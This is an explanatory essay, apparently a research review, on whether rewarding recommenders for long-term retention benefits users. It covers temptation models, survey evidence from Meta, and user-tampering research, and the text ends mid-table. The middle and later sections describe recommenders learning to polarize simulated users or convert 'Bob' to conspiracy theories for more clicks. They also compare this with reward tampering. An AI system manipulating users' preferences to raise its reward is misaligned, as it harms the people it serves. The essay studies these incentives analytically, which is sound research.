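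Even a well-run holdout has limits. Over two years the rest of the product keeps changing, so both versions being compared change too. And because companies assign individual users to each version, a test largely fails to measure how creators would respond if everyone got the change. After YouTube's switch in 2012, a man who had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading called Goodrow to complain that he would have to go back to work.

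## Does a user's return show that the user benefits?

Long platform tests mostly measure use, so treating a rise in use as good for users assumes that people come back to things that benefit them. Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' workshop paper, defends this assumption in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*. He sees a good argument that people who return to a product over months or years are "getting something out of it".

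A user may leave a product because it worked. The dating app Hinge advertises itself as an app that people will delete, since someone who finds a lasting relationship no longer needs it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary from a technology policy center, notes that Hinge surveys its users about how their dates went. If Hinge looked only at retention, it would count a happy couple who left the app as two lost customers. It is harder to tell whether the people who stay are benefiting.

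### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips may be hoping that someone takes the bowl away, but the host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) build a model of online platforms around this problem.

In the model, a user has two selves and sees one item after another. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. With probability p, the item tempts the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

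The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it loses interest, and nothing from items after that. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Every item also takes time the user could have spent on something else, so the value of that alternative, W, is subtracted for each item.

On average, interest lasts for 1/(1−q) items, each with a net benefit of v − W. The user then keeps going until an item fails to tempt the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1−p) items on average, each at a cost of W. The average net benefit of a visit, U, and its average length in items, T, are therefore

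U = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

T = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and stays away if U is negative. The table shows what happens as content becomes more tempting, with v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9.

| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

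From the first row to the fourth, visits nearly double in length while the benefit falls by 90%. When p passes about 0.91, the user quits "cold turkey", so the platform sees no gradual decline beforehand.

Better content can lengthen visits too. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.9 to 0.95, a visit lasts 20 items and the benefit is 20. With q at 0.9 and p just under 0.91, a visit also lasts about 20 items, but the benefit is close to zero. A platform that sees only the length of visits can't tell these cases apart. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform wants to maximize the user's benefit, so even a well-meaning platform has this problem. A browser plug-in that reordered a feed for the user's sake would have it too.

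Some temptation can be good for users, because tempting items are sometimes more valuable. If v = 2 + p, for example, the benefit peaks at about 14.7 when p is 0.68, compared with 10 when nothing is tempting. Visits are longest when p is about 0.95, where the benefit has fallen to zero.

In this model, the user comes back in every row of the table except the last, so a return shows that the visits are worth something on balance. It doesn't distinguish a benefit of 10 from a benefit of 1. A recommender with a long horizon would learn to avoid the last row, because a user who quits provides no more engagement. But if its reward is the number of items consumed, its best policy is to make content more tempting until the user is almost ready to quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can vary only p, the value that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a benefit of exactly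 zero.

A user's return is even limited evidence of benefit only if users decide deliberately when to open the app and correctly estimate what a visit will be worth. If people also open the app on impulse, they may return to something that leaves them worse off.

### Inferring value from the timing of returns

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, allow for impulsive returns. They also drop the all-or-nothing choice between visiting and quitting, and let each visit raise the rate of later visits by an amount that depends on what the user saw. Their tool is a Hawkes process, a type of model that seismologists use for aftershocks. The rate of visits at time t is

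λ(t) = μ + Σ [a₁b₁e^(−b₁s) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂s)]

where μ is the rate of visits that would happen anyway, the sum runs over past visits, and s is the time since each one. The terms with a₁ and b₁ describe impulse, and those with a₂ and b₂ describe value. Each a is the average number of further visits that one visit directly triggers, and each b is how quickly that pull fades.

The key assumption is that the pull of value fades more slowly than the pull of impulse (b₂ is smaller than b₁). A tempting session draws the user back soon or not at all, because people get bored with it, while a valuable session has a lasting effect. In their simulations, Agarwal and colleagues mostly set b₁ to 4 and b₂ to 1. With these values, after one unit of time, the pull of impulse falls to about 2% of its initial strength and the pull of value to about 37%.

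They prove that with enough data a platform can recover both pulls from the times of a user's visits and the content of each session, as long as the two fade at different rates and some technical conditions hold. The platform can then rank items by estimated value alone. In simulations, this achieved the highest utility possible in the setup. Ranking by a mix of value and impulse, a proxy for engagement, achieved about half as much once the two conflicted even slightly.

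These tests used large amounts of data generated by the model itself, including about a million sessions from a single simulated user in one test. A person who opened an app 20 times a day would need 140 years to produce that many, although a platform could pool data from similar users. The proof also assumes that the content of a session doesn't depend on when the user visited before, but real recommenders update on each visit.

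The method can separate a pull that fades quickly from one that fades slowly, but only the assumption about b₁ and b₂ identifies the slow one as value. If some content builds a habit that lasts for months, the method would count the habit as value and recommend more of that content. If habit and value fade at the same rate, the method can't separate them, and in simulations with equal rates, the estimates of what the user valued had very large errors.

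Agarwal and colleagues don't model long-term addiction, and they accept that people may keep returning while their long-term goals go unmet. They still expect their method to be better than optimizing for engagement on average, citing evidence that utility and long-term retention are positively correlated. They also warn that a platform could maximize daily active users by tempting people back often enough. This is a reason not to optimize for retention without distinguishing why people return.

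The time between visits can be ambiguous evidence of whether a user benefits. Wang and colleagues found that the median time to a Pinterest user's next visit was about 2.2 hours shorter after sessions of more than five minutes than after briefer ones. They treat this as one step in how deeper sessions lead to retention. A satisfying session could bring someone back a few hours earlier, but so could an impulse that fades quickly. The pattern would also appear if heavy users simply have longer and more frequent sessions.

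### What the user would otherwise have done

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) models which item users choose rather than how long they stay. Each option has some *enrichment*, the value the user gets from it, and some *temptation*, its immediate appeal. The model assumes that users choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two. One of the researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, kept the DVD for four months and returned it unwatched. The researcher finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

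Users' alternatives also matter for the platform's decision. Suppose two users each give enrichment a weight of 40% when choosing. One would otherwise scroll through another app, and the other would study for an exam.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Thriller | 6 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Prank videos | 2 | 9 | 6.2 |
| Scrolling elsewhere | 1 | 7 | 4.6 |
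| Studying | 10 | 1 | 4.6 |

Recommending only the documentary does nothing for someone who would otherwise be scrolling, because scrolling has a higher choice score. Recommending the thriller raises that person's enrichment from 1 to 6, but adding the prank videos lowers it to 2. For the student, the thriller lowers enrichment from 10 to 6, and the best recommendation is one the student will ignore. Since scrolling and studying have the same choice score, both users respond to every recommendation in the same way, so their behavior on the platform doesn't show which of them the platform is helping.

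Anwar and colleagues therefore combine choices with ratings. They assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it, because rating involves more reflection. If enrichment had a weight of 80% in ratings, the documentary would score 7.4 and the prank videos 3.4, even though the prank videos scored higher when the user was choosing. Comparing choices with ratings gives the platform evidence about temptation that it can't get from choices alone.

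The method did better than recommenders that ignore temptation, in simulations and on MovieLens, a collection of real film ratings. It needs some information about people's alternatives, and ratings would not help it if they were as impulsive as choices. Anwar and colleagues think it suits YouTube and Netflix, where people pick what to watch, better than feeds like X's, where people consume a post just by seeing it.

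### Two users with the same return rate

Suppose Ana and Ben each open a video app 24 times a month. Ana is following a series of woodworking lessons, and Ben usually can't say why he opened the app. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the long-run rate of visits is μ/(1 − a₁ − a₂), where μ is the baseline rate and a₁ and a₂ are the average numbers of further visits that each visit triggers through impulse and through value. Suppose μ is 0.4 visits a day for both users. Each of Ana's visits triggers an average of 0.1 further visits through impulse and 0.4 through value, and Ben's numbers are reversed. Both users then visit 0.8 times a day, or 24 times in a 30-day month.

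If the pull of impulse fades at a rate of 4 per day and the pull of value at 1 per day, 63% of impulse-driven returns happen within six hours, compared with 22% of value-driven returns. Ben's visits therefore come in bursts while Ana's are more spread out, so a platform with enough data could tell them apart.

Suppose instead that Ben opens the app every morning in bed because he has done so for a year, or because a notification arrives at seven. His visits no longer come in bursts, and their timing can look just like Ana's. The company would need other data to tell the two users apart, including some from experiments on groups of similar users.

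| Observation | Users like Ana | Users like Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The company turns off notifications for a random half of them | Visits continue at about the same rate | Visits fall if notifications were prompting them |
| The recommendations get worse for a month | Visits fall | Visits barely change at first |
| The app offers a daily time limit | Few set one below their current use | Many set one below their current use |
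| A survey the next day asks about the time spent | Most are glad of it | Many regret it |
| The app is unavailable for a week | They look for the lessons elsewhere | They don't miss it much after a few days |

None of these observations is conclusive alone. A notification can remind people of something they value, and a habit such as daily language practice can be good for them. Time limits and regret are more informative because they show what people think of their own use. Economists have offered phone users such limits in an experiment on digital addiction. When Bing tested less relevant results, users came back less often, which suggests they had been returning for useful answers.

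### Asking people directly

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) argues that platforms should base their estimates of value on what people say they want. It defines long-term value in terms of users' "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". It ranks the settings people choose for themselves as the most robust evidence and the accounts they follow as the next most robust. Surveys can also help, as can predictions of how users who weren't surveyed would have answered. Widespread regret or loss of self-control is a sign that a design is failing.

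Users' settings are also an imperfect guide to what they want. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms at most a few percent of users use the controls over ranking. They also cite an internal Meta document about a setting that hides the number of likes, which 0.72% of people turned on when it was off by default and 35% left on when it was on by default. If the setting reliably reflected what people wanted, the default would matter much less.

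Many companies therefore ask users about individual items. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop used such surveys. Only a small fraction of users ever see one, so a model has to predict everyone else's answers. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which means they account for about 4% of the variation. Even so, in a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, using predicted answers to "is this worth your time?" when ranking political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

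Survey answers depend heavily on wording. Participants said it was hard to get anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which may be why the top option in one YouTube survey was "absolutely outstanding". People also answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world. According to former employees, Facebook chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. A company can thus search for a wording that supports a decision it already wants to make.

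Meta has also asked people whether they will come back. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users, right after a recommended video, how likely they were to return to the platform to view more posts like it. They collected about 64,000 answers in 18 countries. Separate surveys asked users whether a video had been worth their time and how well it matched their interests.

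The researchers then predicted whether each person would come back to watch videos the next day. A model based on past behavior and other background data was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%. Adding the answer about whether the video was worth the user's time left it at 78%, and the answer about interests made no significant difference either.

Knowing whether someone had found a video worthwhile didn't help to predict their return, which is some evidence against the idea that people return to what they find valuable. The evidence is modest because it concerns one video and one day, and because the model's data on past behavior may already have captured much of what users value. The question about returning measures what users expect to do, so Ben could truthfully answer "very likely" and still wish that he used the app less.

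Meta next trained a model to predict the answers about returning and used it to move videos up or down the feed. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reports of objectionable content fell by about 1.4%, and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%. The drop in complaints is better evidence of a benefit to users than the tiny rise in sessions. The earlier version of the paper, *Retentive Relevance* (2025), linked the intention to return to "long-term effectiveness". The 2026 version refers to the near term instead and states that the results don't establish an effect on longer-run user value, although its title still includes "long-term user value".

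Meta also surveys users about their interests, even though such surveys didn't improve the next-day predictions. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains that models trained only on engagement tend to miss people's true interests, which the company considers important for the product in the long term. The two results are compatible, because something can matter to users without affecting whether they open the app the next day.

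### Why satisfaction rarely moves

A company could instead ask people how satisfied they are with the whole service. Two platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they had used such surveys to evaluate changes, but most ranking changes had effects too small to detect reliably. An internal Facebook document called measures of sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

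Even large changes to a platform do little for users' reported satisfaction or well-being. In 2018 Facebook reorganized its ranking around what it called meaningful social interactions. In a holdout test, the change raised the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being compared with a six-month holdout group. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but measures of well-being didn't change.

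Part of the difficulty is that the effects are small. Large changes to ranking have typically moved broad attitudes by less than 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of answers between people). By the usual formula, an experiment needs about 6,300 survey responses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01.

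An average can also hide larger effects on some people. As Cunningham and colleagues note, an average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. The null results make a large average effect on well-being over a few months unlikely, but they don't rule out serious harm to a minority or effects that take years to build.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms run holdouts of at least 12 months, have them audited and publish the results. It also recommends that they disclose how they measure long-term user value. This disclosure matters as much as the test's length, because a 12-month test that counts only active days still measures only retention.

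Logs record every visit by every user, so Meta could detect a 0.03% rise in sessions within two weeks. Satisfaction surveys reach far fewer people and are much noisier. If a change makes people visit slightly more and feel slightly worse about it, the company will probably detect only the extra visits.

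## Why could a longer horizon reward changing the user?

If a company rewards a recommender for later visits or clicks, the reward is the same whether they come from better recommendations or from a change in the user. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this argument informally in *Human Compatible* (2019). A system can get more clicks by showing people what they already like, but also by making them more predictable, because it is easier to pick items that a predictable person will click on. Russell suggested that people with more extreme political views are more predictable, so a system could gain by making its users' views more extreme.

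Ashton and Franklin (2022) trace their work in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* to a sentence in Russell's book about an algorithm that "learns how to modify the state of its environment", meaning the user's mind. The algorithm can do this without any concept of a mind. If certain sequences of recommendations tend to precede more clicks, training makes those sequences more common.

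Russell's version doesn't specify which recommenders have this incentive or how large the reward has to be. Researchers have since used causal diagrams to work out where the incentive can arise, and a model of changing preferences to work out when influencing users increases total reward.

### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* shows a decision problem as shapes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else that matters. An arrow into a square shows what information is available when that decision is made. Every other arrow points from a cause to its effect.

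*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that chooses a series of posts to maximize a user's clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because some suit the user's interests better than others. They also affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect clicks. The designers want the system to match posts to interests, but they don't want it to polarize the user to get more predictable clicks.

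The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on the user's opinions if it can change its reward by changing those opinions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for this incentive. Suppose the system could choose its effect on the user's opinions separately from all its other effects. The incentive exists if that choice would matter to its reward.

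In an invented example of the test, political posts polarize a user, who then clicks on 60% of them. Apolitical posts leave the user's opinions unchanged and get clicks 40% of the time. With unchanged opinions, the user would click on only 30% of political posts. The policy that gets the most clicks is to show political posts. If the system still showed them but the user had the opinions that apolitical posts would have produced, the click rate would fall from 60% to 30%, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on opinions. In this case, the effect on opinions is the only reason to show political posts, since apolitical ones would otherwise get more clicks.

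Everitt and colleagues prove that the incentive is possible only if the diagram contains a path of arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the reward. Even with such a path, only some numbers create the incentive. A diagram can therefore rule the incentive out, but showing that it exists requires facts about users.

### From a recommendation to a later reward

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) includes a diagram of this kind for recommenders that use reinforcement learning. At each step t, the system has a state Sₜ, which is mostly a record of the user's recent behavior. Its action Aₜ is a recommendation, and the user's response determines the reward Rₜ.

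These three variables don't record why a user clicked. Two students might each click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because friends appear in the photos. Their records would be identical, but the first student would be more likely to click on an article about national politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable θₜ for the interests and opinions that the record misses. It affects the next click, and each recommendation may affect its later value.

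The diagram then contains two kinds of path from a recommendation to a reward:

Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → Rₜ

Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁

Along the upper path, the user clicks on an item and the system gets its reward, as the designers intended. Along the lower path, a recommendation changes the user's interests, the changed user clicks on a later item, and the system gets a reward for that click. Longer versions of the lower path pass through many steps of θ before reaching a reward.

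The lower path explains why the horizon matters. The earliest reward on that path is Rₜ₊₁, which a myopic recommender doesn't count when it chooses Aₜ. Suppose changing a user adds a small amount b to the reward from each of the next 100 recommendations. The discounted total of these gains is 0 at γ = 0, about 9b at γ = 0.9 and about 63b at γ = 0.99.

This result depends on how Kasirzadeh and Evans divide time into steps. They assume that a recommendation changes preferences only after the user has responded to it. In Everitt and colleagues' example, one decision covers a whole series of posts, so changed opinions can increase the system's reward within a single decision.

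### Learnable and exploited tampering

A path in the diagram shows only that the system could affect its reward through the user's preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system has an *instrumental goal* to change something if it is able to do so and the change would raise its expected reward. They use this idea to define two forms of user tampering:

- User tampering is *learnable* if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect θ at some step.
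- A recommender *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

Exploitation means that π(s) ≠ π′(s) for some state s, where π is the policy that training produced and π′ is the policy that the same training would have produced in the hypothetical world.

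Tampering is learnable if it would raise the reward, but a recommender exploits it only if its training process finds it. The recommender may never try the sequence of items that would change a user. Or it may try the sequence but fail to connect it with clicks that come thousands of recommendations later, especially if most users respond unpredictably. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore tested exploitation separately in a simulation, where a standard learning algorithm learned to polarize artificial users.

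Neither definition requires harm to the user. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait model, a recommender with a long horizon shows news because clickbait would disillusion the user. If its choices couldn't disillusion the user, it would show clickbait. Kasirzadeh and Evans count beliefs as part of θ, so by their definition this recommender exploits user tampering when it protects the user's trust. Finding exploitation is evidence that a recommender's choices depend on how they change people, but someone still has to judge whether the changes are bad.

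### Why remedies for reward tampering don't carry over

A similar problem in AI safety is *reward tampering*, in which a system raises its score by interfering with how the score is calculated. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this problem has a different causal structure from a recommender changing its user, even though the user's reaction determines whether a recommendation earns a reward. The remedies proposed for reward tampering may therefore not work for recommenders.

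In the reward-tampering problems that Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss, the reward function has hidden settings with a correct value that the system's actions can't alter. The system works from an estimate of those settings and can gain by corrupting that estimate. A recommender instead changes the user, who is part of its environment. Its reward function stays intact, so a click is worth the same before and after the user changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "transition tampering" because it changes how the environment moves from one state to the next.

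Three of the remedies work only if the hidden variable has no effect on the next state. In a recommender, the hidden variable is the user's preferences, which affect whether the user clicks, and the next state includes those clicks. Designers could remove all traces of past responses from the state, but the system would then have no way to learn which recommendations succeed.

Another remedy, which comes closer to working, is to build a model of the user's preferences first, then reward the recommender for the engagement this model predicts instead of the actual engagement. Changing the user no longer increases the reward, because the model stays the same. But a user who becomes interested in politics on their own would keep getting very little political content. If the designers updated the model from the user's behavior, they would have to separate the changes the recommender caused from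 those that would have happened anyway. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this needs more research. Their argument is strong against the three remedies as originally formulated, but it doesn't rule out remedies designed for recommenders.

### A user whose evaluations change

The diagrams show how influencing the user could increase reward, but not how long the horizon must be for this to happen. Carroll and colleagues address this with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, has states, actions, a rule for what happens next and one reward function. The dynamic version adds a set of "cognitive states" for the user. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ, and an action can change θ as well as the external state s. The same recommendation can therefore be worth 10 to a user today and −100 to them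 next month.

Designers then have to choose whose evaluation counts. One option is to score each moment by the user's evaluation at that moment, which Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*:

U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The model sums reward over a fixed number of steps, H, from t = 0 to H − 1, instead of using a discount factor. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders built with reinforcement learning implicitly maximize real-time reward, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Once a user has changed, their clicks no longer represent their former self.

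A cognitive state θ includes beliefs, moods and appetites as well as preferences, so a change in θ is not always a preference shift. Someone who has had enough cooking videos for one day could count as having changed, even if their general preferences are the same as before.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can expose a user named Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. The original Bob scores exposure at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he scores it at +100.

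The comparison also requires a score for doing nothing. The paper's appendix describes another example as mathematically identical to Bob's, where doing nothing scores +10 in the original state and −100 in the changed one. With these figures, always influencing Bob scores a total of −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200, while always doing nothing scores 10H.

| Steps counted (H) | Always influence | Always do nothing |
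|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influence is therefore worthwhile from the third step, as stated in the main text. Two summary tables in the appendix imply an earlier threshold for Bob. That threshold doesn't fit these payoffs, and the entry for the identical example matches the main text.

With a discount factor and no fixed end, influence averages 200γ − 100 per step, compared with 10 for doing nothing. It beats doing nothing when γ is above 0.55, an effective horizon of about 2.2 steps. If a change loses C once and gains B in every later period, relative to doing nothing, it is worthwhile when γ is above C/(C+B). For Bob, C is 110 and B is 90. This is the earlier clickbait formula with the signs reversed, where a trick that gains G once and loses L in every later period stops being worthwhile when γ is above G/(G+L). A high enough γ therefore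 makes a system give up clickbait and also makes it accept a loss now in order to change a user.

A recommender that maximizes clicks would probably convert Bob at an even lower γ, because clicks don't measure how strongly the original Bob objects. Suppose he clicks on 10% of ordinary videos and never on conspiracy videos, but one conspiracy video converts him and he then clicks on half of the conspiracy videos he is shown. Converting him loses 0.1 expected clicks once and gains 0.4 per video afterwards, so it increases total discounted clicks when γ is above 0.2. Bob's objection would count for more if he quit the platform over it. The example's weakest assumption is that one video is enough to convert him.

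### Is the influence bad for Bob?

A defender of real-time reward could say that perhaps the system should convert Bob, because if the scores are right, he gains far more as a conspiracy theorist than he loses by becoming one. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument assumes we can add up a person's scores over time and compare scores from different versions of that person. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions.

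A critic could also say that if the conversion were that bad, the original Bob would give it a score low enough to outweigh all the later gains. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the original Bob could lower his again, with no natural end.

Carroll and colleagues also construct a case where real-time reward favors an influence that every version of the user opposes. The original user scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed user scores them at 25 and 20. Both prefer inaction, but the changed user scores both options higher. Over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50. Influencing the user for nine steps and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The system earns more by changing the user into one who gives higher scores, even though it doesn't take the action the user prefers until the last step.

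These examples show that a high real-time reward doesn't establish that an influence is good for the user, but they don't show that influence is generally harmful. In another example, a woman named Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge at first, but once she has more energy she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob. The model represents both cases with the same payoffs, so that judgment has to come from facts or values outside the model. Even Diana's case is open to dispute, since she may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone.

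### When a long enough horizon makes influence optimal

Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result than Bob's case. In their definitions, a policy influences the user if it changes the probabilities of how the user's cognitive state develops, compared with an *inaction policy*, under which the system always does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximizes it influences the user.

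This definition includes side effects, while the definition of an instrumental control incentive doesn't. Suppose a designer rewards a recommender only for choosing items as randomly as possible. The user's opinions don't affect that reward, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on them. But if a random feed changes people's opinions, the objective still creates an influence incentive, because every policy that maximizes the reward changes them.

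Inaction is hard to define for a recommender, because it has to show something. Inaction could mean an empty feed, a chronological one or whatever the platform showed before. Carroll and colleagues treat showing news as inaction in their clickbait example and acknowledge that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

The theorem, which they call Theorem 1, covers a user with an original cognitive state θ₀ and one possible changed state θ₁. The user changes only if the system takes a particular action in a situation it can reach, and can never change back. Let s₀ be the starting situation and s₁ the situation just after the change. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from s and θ. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

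r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where the maximum covers all policies π₀ that never change the user. Then, if H is large enough, every policy that maximizes real-time reward changes the user. In words, if the system can earn a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without it, a long enough horizon makes the change optimal.

The proof compares a one-time cost with a gain that keeps growing:

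1. Construct a policy that reaches the necessary situation as quickly as possible, changes the user and then follows π.
2. The steps before the change can lose only a fixed amount. They have no effect on the long-run average.
3. With finitely many situations and no randomness, any fixed rule eventually repeats a cycle. Its total reward over H steps is therefore H times its average, give or take a constant.
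4. The new policy's lead over any policy that leaves the user alone is at least εH − K, where K is a constant that covers all the one-time losses. Once H is greater than K/ε, the new policy is ahead.

Carroll and colleagues finish the proof slightly differently, by finding the necessary horizon for each policy that leaves the user alone and taking the largest. This assumes that the number of such policies is finite, so it doesn't quite cover policies that vary with the time remaining. The theorem still holds because the bound in step 4 covers them. In a finite system without randomness, even these policies can beat the best long-run average by only a constant amount in total.

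The horizon may need to be very long. Suppose changing a user first reduces clicks by 10 in total, then adds 0.001 clicks per recommendation. The gain makes up for the loss only after 10,000 further recommendations, or 50 days for someone who sees 200 items a day. A system that adds up rewards over a single session would not be rewarded for making this change, but one that plans over a year would.

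The theorem applies only if the changed user provides more reward, which depends on the user and the kind of change. In the clickbait model, disillusioned users provide less reward, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a patient system to disillusion people. But if some people watch more after developing a taste for outrage, or for woodworking, a patient system has a reason to cultivate that taste in them.

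### How much depends on the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the user has only two cognitive states and never changes without the system's help. The second assumption matters more. With many possible changed states, leaving the user alone would still yield less reward over a long enough horizon, as long as the system could reach at least one state with a higher average reward. But real people develop new interests on their own, and if a user was about to become more engaged anyway, the best policy might be to wait.

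An attempt that might fail needs a longer horizon to be worthwhile. If exposure converted Bob only one time in 20, each attempt would still lose 110 compared with doing nothing, but it would gain an average of only 4.5 for each remaining step. The average gain would exceed the loss only if at least 25 steps remained after the attempt, compared with two when conversion is certain.

Irreversibility is more important, because it lets even a tiny gain add up without limit. In the example of the 10 clicks, if the user's new taste fades after 5,000 recommendations, the system recovers only half of the clicks it gave up to change the user, so the change isn't worthwhile at any horizon. A change doesn't have to be permanent to be worthwhile, though. Bob returns to his original state if the system does nothing, but influencing him is still worthwhile because the system can keep him converted with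 actions that he now scores at +100.

The assumption that the reward comes from the changed user is realistic for recommenders that learn from current clicks, watch time or visits. A company would have to deliberately prevent this, for example by scoring recommendations with a model of the user's earlier preferences.

The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which a real recommender may not find. Carroll and colleagues assume that the user's reward functions and how they change are known, whereas a platform has to learn both from noisy records of behavior. They leave open whether current recommenders discover harmful strategies that take a long time to increase reward.

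## Do recommenders learn to change users in simulation?

A long enough horizon can make changing a user the best policy, but a recommender still has to learn how. Testing this on real people would raise ethical problems, so researchers have used simulated users, whose preferences they can also measure exactly. The four main experiments appeared between 2020 and 2023 and are tiny compared with a real platform.

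### Polarizing users for clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a standard algorithm would learn user tampering. Their recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It receives a reward of 1 for every click. It has data on how many posts from each source it has shown and how many the user clicked, but not on the user's opinions.

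The simulation has five users. The "strong left" user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. The "moderate left" user clicks on 30% of left-wing, 25% of centrist and 10% of right-wing posts. Two right-wing users mirror them, and the centrist clicks on 40% of centrist posts and 20% of the rest. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their probability of clicking on left-wing posts rises by a random factor, but never above 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way. This rule crudely models a 2018 finding by Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

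Suppose each opposing post multiplies a user's probability of clicking on posts from their own side by 1.1. Showing the strong left user 30 left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing posts first would get less than one click from those seven, but would raise the probability to 75%. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, would then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18.

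Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. They set γ to 0.999, so a click on the last post counts for about 97% as much as a click on the first. With left-wing users, the trained recommender followed a strategy in three phases:

1. During roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and the user's clicks revealed which side the user was on.
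2. During the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked.
3. During the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts to a user who now clicked on them much more often.

Right-wing users got the same pattern with left and right reversed. The centrist got content that centrists already preferred. The polarization rule doesn't apply to centrists, so they act as a control. The same algorithm with the same reward didn't recommend unpopular posts when those posts couldn't change the user. The three phases also appeared with four users who weren't in the training set.

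For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran a recommender that chose at random and another that chose at random for the first ten posts, then stuck with the source that had the best click rate so far. They describe the second recommender's total reward as "similar" to that of the trained recommender. This worries them because repeated retraining kept producing the polarizing strategy even though a cruder policy got about as much reward.

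The comparison is imperfect because the simple rule's random phase includes three or four opposing posts on average. With the factor of 1.1, three of them would raise the strong left user's click probability from 40% to 53%, so the rule polarizes people by accident. But if the rewards really are close, a platform could forbid the deliberate strategy and lose little reward.

### When users can leave

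The simulated users in that experiment stay for all 30 posts whatever they see. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) let them leave early. Each user has a satisfaction score that rises with every click and falls with every ignored post. Once the score drops below a threshold, the user may quit. A session lasts up to 500 posts.

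Each user in Sparr's simulation has a political position between −1 and 1. Users move toward a post that is close to their position and away from one that is more than 1 away. Sparr trained one recommender to maximize all clicks, another to maximize clicks on far-left and far-right posts only, and a third to maximize clicks on moderate posts only. Each recommender lost 1 point when a user quit. The table gives the results for 1,000 test users.

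| Recommender | Click rate | Users who quit |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17% | 100% |
| Hand-written rule (explore, then repeat the favorite) | 61% | 20% |
| Trained on all clicks | 60% | 15% |
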